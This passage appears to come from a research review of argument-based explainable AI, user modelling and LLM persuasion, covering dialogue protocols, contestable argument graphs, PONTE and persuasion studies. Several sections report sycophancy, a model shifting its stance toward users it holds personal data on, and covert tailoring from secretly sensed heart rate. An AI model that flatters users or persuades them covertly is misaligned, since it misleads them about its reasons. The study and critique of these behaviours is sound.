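| Strongest argument each turn | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% | 14.9% |
| Strongest argument each turn | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% | 13.3% |
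| Strongest argument each turn | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% | 11.3% |
| Argument with the largest calculated effect | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% | 20.1% |

Resolution rates rose mainly because the system yielded to the person. When it accepted everything the person told it, more than half of the disagreements were resolved, but the person adopted the system's verdict less often than when it gave their arguments no weight. Yielding is sensible if the person knows more than the system, but it would let someone disputing a rejected loan application change the outcome by making things up. The exchanges assume that participants are truthful, and Rago and colleagues warn about the dangers of a credulous system.

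No people took part, so these rates depend on how the person was simulated. A constant deduction is a crude model of confirmation bias, since it is the same for a mild preference and a firm conviction. The simulation also assumes that if both sides know two arguments, they agree on whether one attacks or supports the other, but in the flu-vaccine dialogues many participants did not see the attacks that the researchers had intended.

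### Protocols from recorded explanations

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) derived a protocol from 398 explanation dialogues rather than from theory. Their sources included journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and Supreme Court transcripts. The researchers labelled each part of a dialogue, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counterargument, and looked for common sequences.

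In the resulting protocol, an explanation can contain an argument. The listener asks a question, and the explainer answers it or asks the listener to clarify it. The listener can then acknowledge the answer, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute opens a separate loop of arguments and counterarguments, after which the explanation can continue.

The recordings differ from DR-Arg in two ways. First, explainers asked clarifying questions, a move DR-Arg doesn't have. These questions let a system find out what the listener wants to know without guessing. Second, in most types of dialogue, the most likely ending was an explanation rather than an acknowledgement. If people behave the same way with a system that waits for "understand", the system often won't receive it.

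Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people playing a computer version of the board game *Ticket to Ride*. An assistant used the opponent's moves and eye movements to predict which railway routes they would build, and explained its predictions by chat. When one player objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso, the assistant agreed and revised its prediction.

Of 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol, and in the other five people combined moves in ways it didn't allow. This count overstates the support for the protocol, because a researcher secretly wrote the assistant's messages and followed the protocol, so only the players' moves could test it. The study also did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone understand the predictions.

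### Asking about the steps of a plan

*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) presents a narrower dialogue in which the listener checks a plan piece by piece. The listener can ask four kinds of question: whether the plan solves the problem, whether an action can be carried out, whether a situation can arise and whether the plan achieves a goal. The planner has a template for answering each kind.

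In the paper's example, block A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to put C on A. The plan is to take A off B, take B off C and put C on A. The listener first asks whether this is a solution, and the planner lists the situation after each step and shows that the final situation meets the goal. The listener then asks whether it is possible to take A off B. The planner replies that it is, because A is on B and nothing is on A.

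Each question counts as an attack on the planner's argument, and each answer attacks the question. If the plan is valid, the planner can answer every question, so its argument is accepted under the grounded semantics.

This guarantee assumes a listener who accepts whatever the semantics accepts and believes only facts from the planner's own model. The planner doesn't need a model of such a listener, because the listener has no beliefs that could conflict with its own. The traveller who thinks the line is often late is not such a listener. They can ask whether they could take the train, but they can't tell the planner about the delays. The questions are also limited to whether a plan works, not whether another would be better.

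### Letting the listener edit the argument graph

Some researchers go further and let the listener change the arguments behind a decision, and they call such a decision contestable. Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) describe an architecture in which a language model proposes arguments, each linked to its source text, and a separate program calculates which ones stand. If the listener adds or changes an argument, the program recalculates the whole graph.

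In the paper's medication example, one argument for recommending drug X is that the symptoms match a condition, and the other is that X treats that condition effectively. The physician adds a contraindication, which attacks the second argument. The paper describes this as "potentially flipping the conclusion", but whether the conclusion flips depends on how the system calculates it.

In a deductive argument that needs both premises, defeating one is enough to defeat the recommendation. DF-QuAD can give a different result. Suppose the recommendation starts at 0.5, the match with the symptoms has a weight of 0.8, the drug's effectiveness 0.7 and the contraindication 0.9:

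| What the contraindication attacks | Strength of "prescribe X" |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before the physician's edit) | 0.97 |
| The argument that X is effective | 0.91 |
| The recommendation itself | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.46 |

If the physician attacks only the argument about effectiveness, the recommendation barely weakens, because the matching symptoms are still a separate reason to prescribe the drug. The physician has to attack both arguments to bring the recommendation's strength below 0.5. So a listener may supply the decisive fact, attach it to a reasonable argument and still fail to change a wrong recommendation. To contest the decision effectively, they need to understand both the medicine and how the graph works.

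Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether checking and correcting arguments takes longer than making the decision alone. They call for studies of whether people and systems make better decisions together, because existing benchmarks mostly test separate tasks such as extracting arguments from text.

### Arguments written by a language model

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system of this kind that judges whether claims are true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and in a larger version also writes an argument for and against each of these. The model then rates how convincing each argument is. DF-QuAD combines the ratings into a final strength for the claim, and the system accepts the claim if that strength is above 0.5.

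In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it had given a fallacious counterargument a weight of 0.9. When a user lowered this to 0.5, the system accepted the claim. Freedman and colleagues prove that giving more weight to an argument on the claim's side can't lower the claim's strength, and that giving more weight to one on the other side can't raise it. An edit may still have no effect. If one supporting argument already has a strength of 1, for instance, the combined support is also 1, however many others the user adds.

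The system was about as accurate as standard prompting methods with the same models from 2023 and 2024. With GPT-4o mini, it judged 81% of claims about common misconceptions correctly, compared with 79% when the model reasoned step by step. On medical claims, it scored 71%, compared with 72% for step-by-step reasoning and 74% when the model was asked directly.

The argument graph faithfully explains the final calculation, because the verdict follows from the arguments and weights alone. It doesn't explain why the language model gave a bad argument a weight of 0.9. A user who doesn't spot the fallacy sees a high weight and can't check where it came from. The paper reports accuracy tests but leaves user studies to future work.

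### Corrections that apply to future cases

A correction in that system affects only one claim, so the system can make the same mistake again. Dejl, Williams and Toni address this with ArgEval in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), and apply it to treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

ArgEval first uses a language model to list the possible treatments from clinical guidelines and build a general argument graph for each. Each argument has a condition that specifies which patients it applies to. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves brain areas responsible for functions such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For a particular patient, ArgEval then removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met and calculates how strongly the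 rest support each treatment.

If a doctor corrects an argument in the general graph, the change applies to every later patient who meets its condition. In a case study by Dejl and colleagues, correcting the graph after a single case substantially improved the system's recommendations. Overall, ArgEval performed competitively with a language model that reasoned about each case, and it used far less computation.

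The same mechanism would apply a mistaken correction to later patients. It also needs the relevant facts about each patient. For example, if a travel assistant stored the argument "trains make you ill" with the condition "gets travel-sick", it would need data on which travellers get travel-sick. That is information about the listener, even though the system uses it to make the decision rather than to choose an explanation.

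### Comparing options instead of defending one

All of these systems except ArgEval start from a single decision or claim. Evaluative AI instead shows people several options with the evidence for and against each. Tim Miller proposed it in response to studies in which people given a recommendation with an explanation either relied on it too heavily or dismissed it without much thought.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking options with weighted argument graphs. In its simplified medical example, symptoms support or attack possible diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. When all arguments start with neutral weights, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. The doctor can see which symptoms led to these scores and change the evidence or the weights.

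Yin and colleagues also set out principles for a good ranking, such as that new evidence for an option should never lower its rank. Several existing formulas satisfy this principle, but it is unclear whether any keeps the ranking stable when the weights change slightly. This could matter a lot in the example, where any small change might break the tie between antivirals and antibiotics. The paper is a proposal and includes no study with users.

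An evaluative AI version of the travel assistant would list the arguments for and against both the train and the car. It would tell everyone about the delays and the rebuilt line, without estimating who was worried about them. This could alert travellers to delays they had never thought of, which is a drawback if the system is meant to sell the train but not if it is meant to help people choose. The explanation would also be longer, and the listener may already know much of it.

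### What the listener still has to supply

In DR-Arg, the traveller who gets travel-sick could refute the recommendation with an objection that no user model contained: "Trains make me ill, so I shouldn't take one." The assistant would have no counterargument, so it would say "understand" and leave its recommendation unchanged. With an editable graph, the same objection could change the recommendation.

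Both systems first have to recognise the objection. DR-Arg assumes that the two parties use the same logical language and never misunderstand each other. If that language has no statement for travel sickness, the assistant can't record what the traveller said or work out that it counts against the train. A language model could translate the objection into a new argument, but it would also have to connect that argument to the right part of the graph. The contraindication example shows that this connection matters.

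These dialogues also depend on listeners knowing what to ask. In DR-Arg, listeners can ask follow-up questions only about premises the system has already used, not about what it has left out. Even with a menu of questions, 11 of the 48 people in the Roomie study stopped after one, and their comprehension was little better than guessing. Madumal and colleagues found hardly any arguing in their recordings of people talking to chatbots, although it was common in most of the conversations between people. A "refute" button would not have helped Margaret, the 72-year-old with the confusing medication app, because she didn't understand the app's answer well enough to object.

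These systems can't tell why a listener stops asking questions. DR-Arg takes "understand" to mean that the listener has no questions or objections left, and treats the decision as following from what they now know. Mahesar and Parsons' system ends with the verdict "explanation is acceptable" as soon as the listener has nothing more to ask, whether they have understood the plan or given up on it.

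## User models and tailored arguments from large language models

With a large language model, designers no longer have to list in advance what a listener might think. Suppose a traveller writes, "I have a big pitch at nine and I feel queasy on anything that rocks." The model can infer that the traveller cares about punctuality and may get travel-sick, and tailor an argument to them.

### Where the user model is stored

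An ordinary chatbot has no separate user model. The conversation so far is part of the language model's input, and whatever the model infers about the traveller shows only in its next reply. Neither the designer nor the traveller can look up or correct the inference.

Other systems make the language model write down its guess about the user. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, built a debating system from GPT-4 Turbo and a set of formal dialogue rules. Before each reply, the system writes a short note inferring the other person's position and strategy, then chooses its own. People can check the written guess, but the reply may not follow from it.

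The user model can also be a text that lasts from one conversation to the next. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared two versions of such a text. The first was a description that a language model wrote from each person's answers to a long questionnaire, so a score of 4 out of 5 might become "often stays on task". It stayed the same throughout the study. The second was a summary of the person's earlier conversations, which the system updated every day.

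### PONTE: four numbers and a set of checks

*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) separates the facts of an explanation from its tailoring to the user. A conventional program predicts, for example, someone's risk of diabetes. SHAP then scores how much each input contributed to the prediction, and a second tool looks for changes to the inputs that would alter it. The language model only puts these results into words.

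The user model consists of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- technicality, from plain words to specialist terms and figures;
- verbosity, from clipped statements to flowing prose;
- depth, from separate remarks about each factor to an account of how they interact;
- actionability, from describing the decision to listing steps that would change it.

The numbers start from a standard profile, such as "patient" or "clinician". PONTE then works in a loop:

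1. A language model writes an explanation to match the four numbers.
2. A program compares the figures in the text with the original results. It also checks that the text mentions every input that would have to change for a different outcome.
3. A language model scores the style. If the text fails any check, PONTE sends it back with corrections, up to ten times.
4. The listener comments in their own words. A language model converts the comment into four numbers Δ between −1 and 1, and PONTE updates the user model *s*:

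*s*′ = *s* + 0.2Δ, with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to that limit.

If technicality is at 0.7 and the listener complains that the text is far too technical, Δ might be −1 for that dimension, which lowers technicality to 0.5. A second complaint would lower it to 0.3. In Persona, the latest rating completely replaces the old belief. Here, a comment can shift a preference by at most 0.2, which limits the effect of a careless comment but means that a badly wrong starting profile takes several comments to correct.

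Vineis and colleagues compared PONTE with a single attempt by the same language models. The table shows how many texts passed two of the checks:

| Task and language model | All relevant inputs mentioned, single attempt | With PONTE | Style matched, single attempt | With PONTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Kimi-k2.5 | 80% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Diabetes, GPT-OSS | 95% | 97% | 39% | 94% |
| Loans, Kimi-k2.5 | 88% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
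| Loans, GPT-OSS | 91% | 98% | 86% | 99% |

The figures in the text were already correct in 96% to 99% of single attempts, and in all of PONTE's texts. These improvements arise partly because PONTE rewrites a text until it passes the checks that also produce the scores. A text could pass the check on figures by quoting the right blood sugar level and still misdescribe how it affects the risk. An optional step looks up supporting claims in medical or financial literature, which should reduce such errors.

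The evidence from people is limited. Seventeen participants played roles such as patient or bank officer and rated the texts as low, medium or high on each dimension of style. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the intended style, technicality scored 0.86 and depth 0.69. Random answers would average 0.5 for a target of low or high and 0.67 for a target of medium, so readers barely noticed the intended depth. Because the participants were playing roles, the study didn't test whether PONTE can learn anyone's real preferences. It also didn't test what they had understood.

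PONTE's user model covers how to talk to the listener, but not what they believe. A traveller worried about delays would get a shorter or plainer argument for taking the train, but it still wouldn't mention delays. Margaret, the 72-year-old with the medication app, would probably have seen less jargon, since the "patient" profile would have started her with plainer language. But if she had still been confused and put the phone down, PONTE would have had no comment to learn from.

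### OmouAI: simulated people in a policy debate

A language model can also play the listener, or someone else whose views matter. *OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated people, or personas, to help a user think through a policy, such as closing a city centre to cars. Each persona has three to five values, a list of the kinds of evidence it accepts and a setting for how cautiously it reasons from that evidence. Some personas represent people the policy would affect, some are experts who argue only from evidence, and a devil's advocate only attacks.

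The personas add arguments to a shared graph, and the language model gives each argument a starting score between 0 and 1. The score depends on the evidence the persona finds if the claim is about facts or consequences, and on the persona's values if the claim is about what ought to happen. A formula such as DF-QuAD then calculates a verdict on the policy and on goals the user has chosen, such as the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals.

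Users write in ordinary language. The system restates each objection as an argument and proposes which part of the graph it attacks or supports, and the user confirms or corrects this. In the train example, the system could record "Trains make me ill" as an attack on the recommendation if the traveller approves. In the medication example, this step would also have given the physician a chance to see where the system was placing the contraindication in the graph, though the physician would still have had to know the right place.

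Vasileiou and colleagues want the personas to counteract sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. They have yet to report a trial with users, and they warn that the arguments reflect the biases of the underlying model. One such bias is a tendency to repeat the same arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human and machine contributions to 195 New York Times debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the main arguments by human writers were unique, compared with 3.4% of those by language models. Personas, which those models were not given, might have made their arguments more varied. Still, a simulated panel is likely to miss an unusual objection such as travel sickness.

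### Testing explanations on simulated listeners

Simulated listeners are an easy way to test explanations before people see them, and PONTE used them too. When a language model played the listener, 94% to 98% of runs reached the target style, after an average of 1.9 rounds of feedback. When three people played the same roles, 75% of the diabetes runs and all of the loan runs reached it. The human sample is tiny, but the simulated listeners may have been easier to satisfy.

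Chen, Chen and Li (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that change their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, in which one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight language models played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

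The eight models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. A model that always gave the same answer would have been wrong 50% of the time, since half the replies had succeeded. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an agreement score of 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models also responded to different features of a reply than people did. Replies with new content were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. Confident wording helped persuade people but made no clear difference to the models. Purely emotional appeals changed people's minds 42% of the time and the models' 24% of the time, though these made up only 1% of replies.

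The instructions also mattered, because every model was harder to convince when acting as an observer predicting the poster's reaction than when acting as the poster. The error rates for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite imply that it accepted about 80% of the replies when acting as the poster and about 20% as an observer, compared with a true rate of 50%. A developer who tested explanations on this model could report either figure for the same texts, depending on the instructions.

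Predicting one stranger's reaction is hard, and the study didn't test how well people do it. The models were also given only the post, so a good description of each poster might improve their predictions. But simulating more listeners wouldn't remove a consistent bias toward the wrong features. Adding other language models may not help much either, since the eight agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

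Sometimes an argument moves simulated listeners in the opposite direction from people. Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people and language models to rate answers to common-sense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). On one set of questions, adding an argument for the correct answer raised the models' average ratings by 0.25 to 0.31 and lowered people's by 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, people take it to be only plausible. A developer who relied on simulated listeners would have added an argument that made people less confident in the right answer.

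Simulated listeners can still help find technical faults, such as an objection that receives no reply or a dialogue that never ends. Researchers need human participants to determine which of two explanations people will find clearer or more convincing.

### How much tailoring adds

The best-known figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In its online debates, GPT-4 with demographic information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of increasing the opponent's agreement than a human debater did. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* explains this comparison in its account of the preprint, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misreports the figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

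The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), also reports that GPT-4's odds without personal information were 21.3% higher than those of human debaters, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.31). Dividing the result with personal information by this one suggests that the information raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%, but both figures are so uncertain that the true gain could be much smaller.

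Three other studies compare tailored messages with untailored ones more directly. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested several ways of using personal information in political conversations. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, wrote charity appeals for readers of a particular age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, secretly passed people's heart rate and pupil size to a chatbot arguing with them in virtual reality.

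| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result for the tailored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 people | Human debaters | Odds of greater agreement 81.2% higher (95% interval: 26.0% to 160.7%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 91,000 conversations across the project | AI without personal information | A small gain compared with those from larger models and extra training |
| Caffier and colleagues, study 1 | 658 people | General appeals | No significant gain in donations |
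| Caffier and colleagues, study 2 | 642 people | General appeals | 13.7% of a 10-cent bonus donated per appeal, compared with 11.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | 24 people | Same chatbot without body signals | Rated 1.42 points more persuasive out of 7 while the sensing was secret |

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of comparison. When GPT-4 is given personal information and beats a human debater, much of its advantage may come from the model itself and little from the information.

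How much tailoring adds also depends on the quality of the untailored message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it state more checkable facts, and a message full of relevant facts may leave little for tailoring to add. In a conversation, an untailored system also gets information from what the listener says. If a traveller brings up delays, a chatbot can respond to them even without a profile of the traveller.

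Language models may also use the wrong details. *Tailored Truths* (2025) cites earlier findings that they often have difficulty identifying which context matters, and that using a single trait can work better. For instance, the assistant could learn very little about travel sickness from a traveller's age and politics.

Another possible explanation for the large effect in the study by Wei and colleagues is that people found a more assertive chatbot more persuasive. Along with the body signals, the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which changed its style. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the signals. The researchers could have tested whether the signals themselves mattered by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate.

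Caffier and colleagues did include a deliberately wrong user model. Some participants read appeals for people unlike them, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a text for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. These are the average ratings of the AI-written appeals in the second study, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Appeal written for | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|
| People like the reader | 4.93 |
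| Nobody in particular | 4.94 |
| People unlike the reader | 4.55 |

On this measure, a correct profile brought no gain and a wrong one lowered the result by 0.39 points. Across AI-written and human-written appeals, however, a correct profile raised donations by 2.6 percentage points of the bonus, about a quarter of a cent, and a wrong one lowered them by only 0.1 points. Whether a system should guess the listener's profile therefore depends on the outcome being measured and on how often the guess is right.

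### Convincing without understanding

Successful persuasion is also unreliable evidence that a system understood the listener. In de Wynter and Yuan's debates, 11% of the people who argued with their system said they had changed their position. The researchers also played audio versions of the debates to three groups of five people. Listeners who didn't know AI was involved changed their minds 62% of the time, compared with about 34% in the two groups who did know.

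Four other language models then assessed the debates, for instance by judging whether a speaker had given reasons and whether those reasons supported the claim. Professional annotators agreed closely with one another on such questions, with an average agreement score of 0.86. The models' agreement with the annotators reached 0.6 at best, and no model averaged more than 0.3. People judged 24% of the debates to be draws, while GPT-4o did so for 2%.

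In the version published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, de Wynter and Yuan conclude that language models can sustain a convincing debate without being able to show that they understand its structure. The evidence is incomplete, because the models that assessed the debates were not the ones that took part in them. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might do better. The result is still a reason for caution about user models. If a traveller takes the train after reading a fluent argument, this doesn't show that the assistant had identified what was bothering them.

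The experiment by Palta and colleagues shows how far a fluent argument can shift judgments on matters that people already understand. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued against this answer on the grounds that many people share a bedroom. That adds no evidence about the person in the question, but arguments of this kind still moved people's ratings:

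| Argument shown with the answer | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

All three presentations brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. The result for showing both arguments matters for evaluative AI, which shows people the evidence for and against each option. On easy questions, this could make people less certain of an answer they had right. On a difficult medical decision, where people don't already know the answer, the arguments might supply information they need.

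### Whom tailoring serves

The best argument for tailoring explanations is that a correct explanation can still fail to help. Mathur and Desai describe Kimi, a student who gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, an AI tutor correctly tells her to subtract 3 from both sides and then divide by 2. Repeating these steps doesn't help because Kimi's arithmetic is fine, but she is misreading which term to isolate first. A tutor that modelled her mistake could explain that point without being any less accurate.

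Tailoring of this kind changes which facts the system mentions and how it presents them. It becomes a problem when the system also changes its conclusion to suit the listener. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) had 266 people discuss controversial topics with a language model that had taken a position. Some read fixed statements, some had an ordinary debate, and some debated a model that also had personal information about them. People's opinions hardly changed, while the model's stance moved more, narrowing the gap between them. Giving the model personal information made both shifts larger.

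A system should change its position when a listener gives it a good argument. But a listener's background is rarely evidence about a controversial question, so it shouldn't make the system more willing to agree. A tendency to agree for this reason could be hard to spot in an explanation. A travel assistant that knows its user likes driving might recommend the car and then produce plausible reasons for it. The recommendation would fit the user's views, and the user would have no sign that someone else would have received a different one.

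Secret tailoring makes this harder to detect. In the study by Wei and colleagues, participants didn't know during the first two conversations that the chatbot was using their heart rate and pupil size. After the researchers told them, the advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the drop may have had another cause. Over all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those that used the signals and 26% of those that didn't, and the researchers found no clear evidence that disclosure reduced this effect. People who know that a system measures their pulse also can't tell from that alone which of its replies would have been different without the measurement.

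Tailoring may also change what people do outside a single conversation. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But people with a personalised model sought advice and shared information differently from the others. If personalisation leads people to reveal more, the system can build a more detailed user model, which could serve them better or make them easier to influence.

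Researchers need a measure other than how many minds a system changes to tell these outcomes apart. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose deliberative polling as a standard, in which people learn about an issue and discuss it with others before giving their opinion again. A language model's influence is easier to defend if it moves people in the same direction as the poll does. The benchmark covers 65 policy proposals and was used in an experiment with 4,088 people in the United States. An equivalent test for explanations would check whether listeners can say why the system decided as it did and notice when its reasons are bad.

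In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) would rather have language models question people than persuade them. In their example, a child asks how to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT offered a strategy for winning the argument without asking the child's age or reasons for wanting the phone. When instructed to challenge the user from several angles, ChatGPT-4 Turbo first asked for the child's most compelling reasons for needing a new phone. Musi and colleagues give sample dialogues but report no test with users. Some people will find such questions tiresome, but a travel assistant that asked "What puts you off the train?" could learn about the travel sickness from the traveller, who could also decline to answer.
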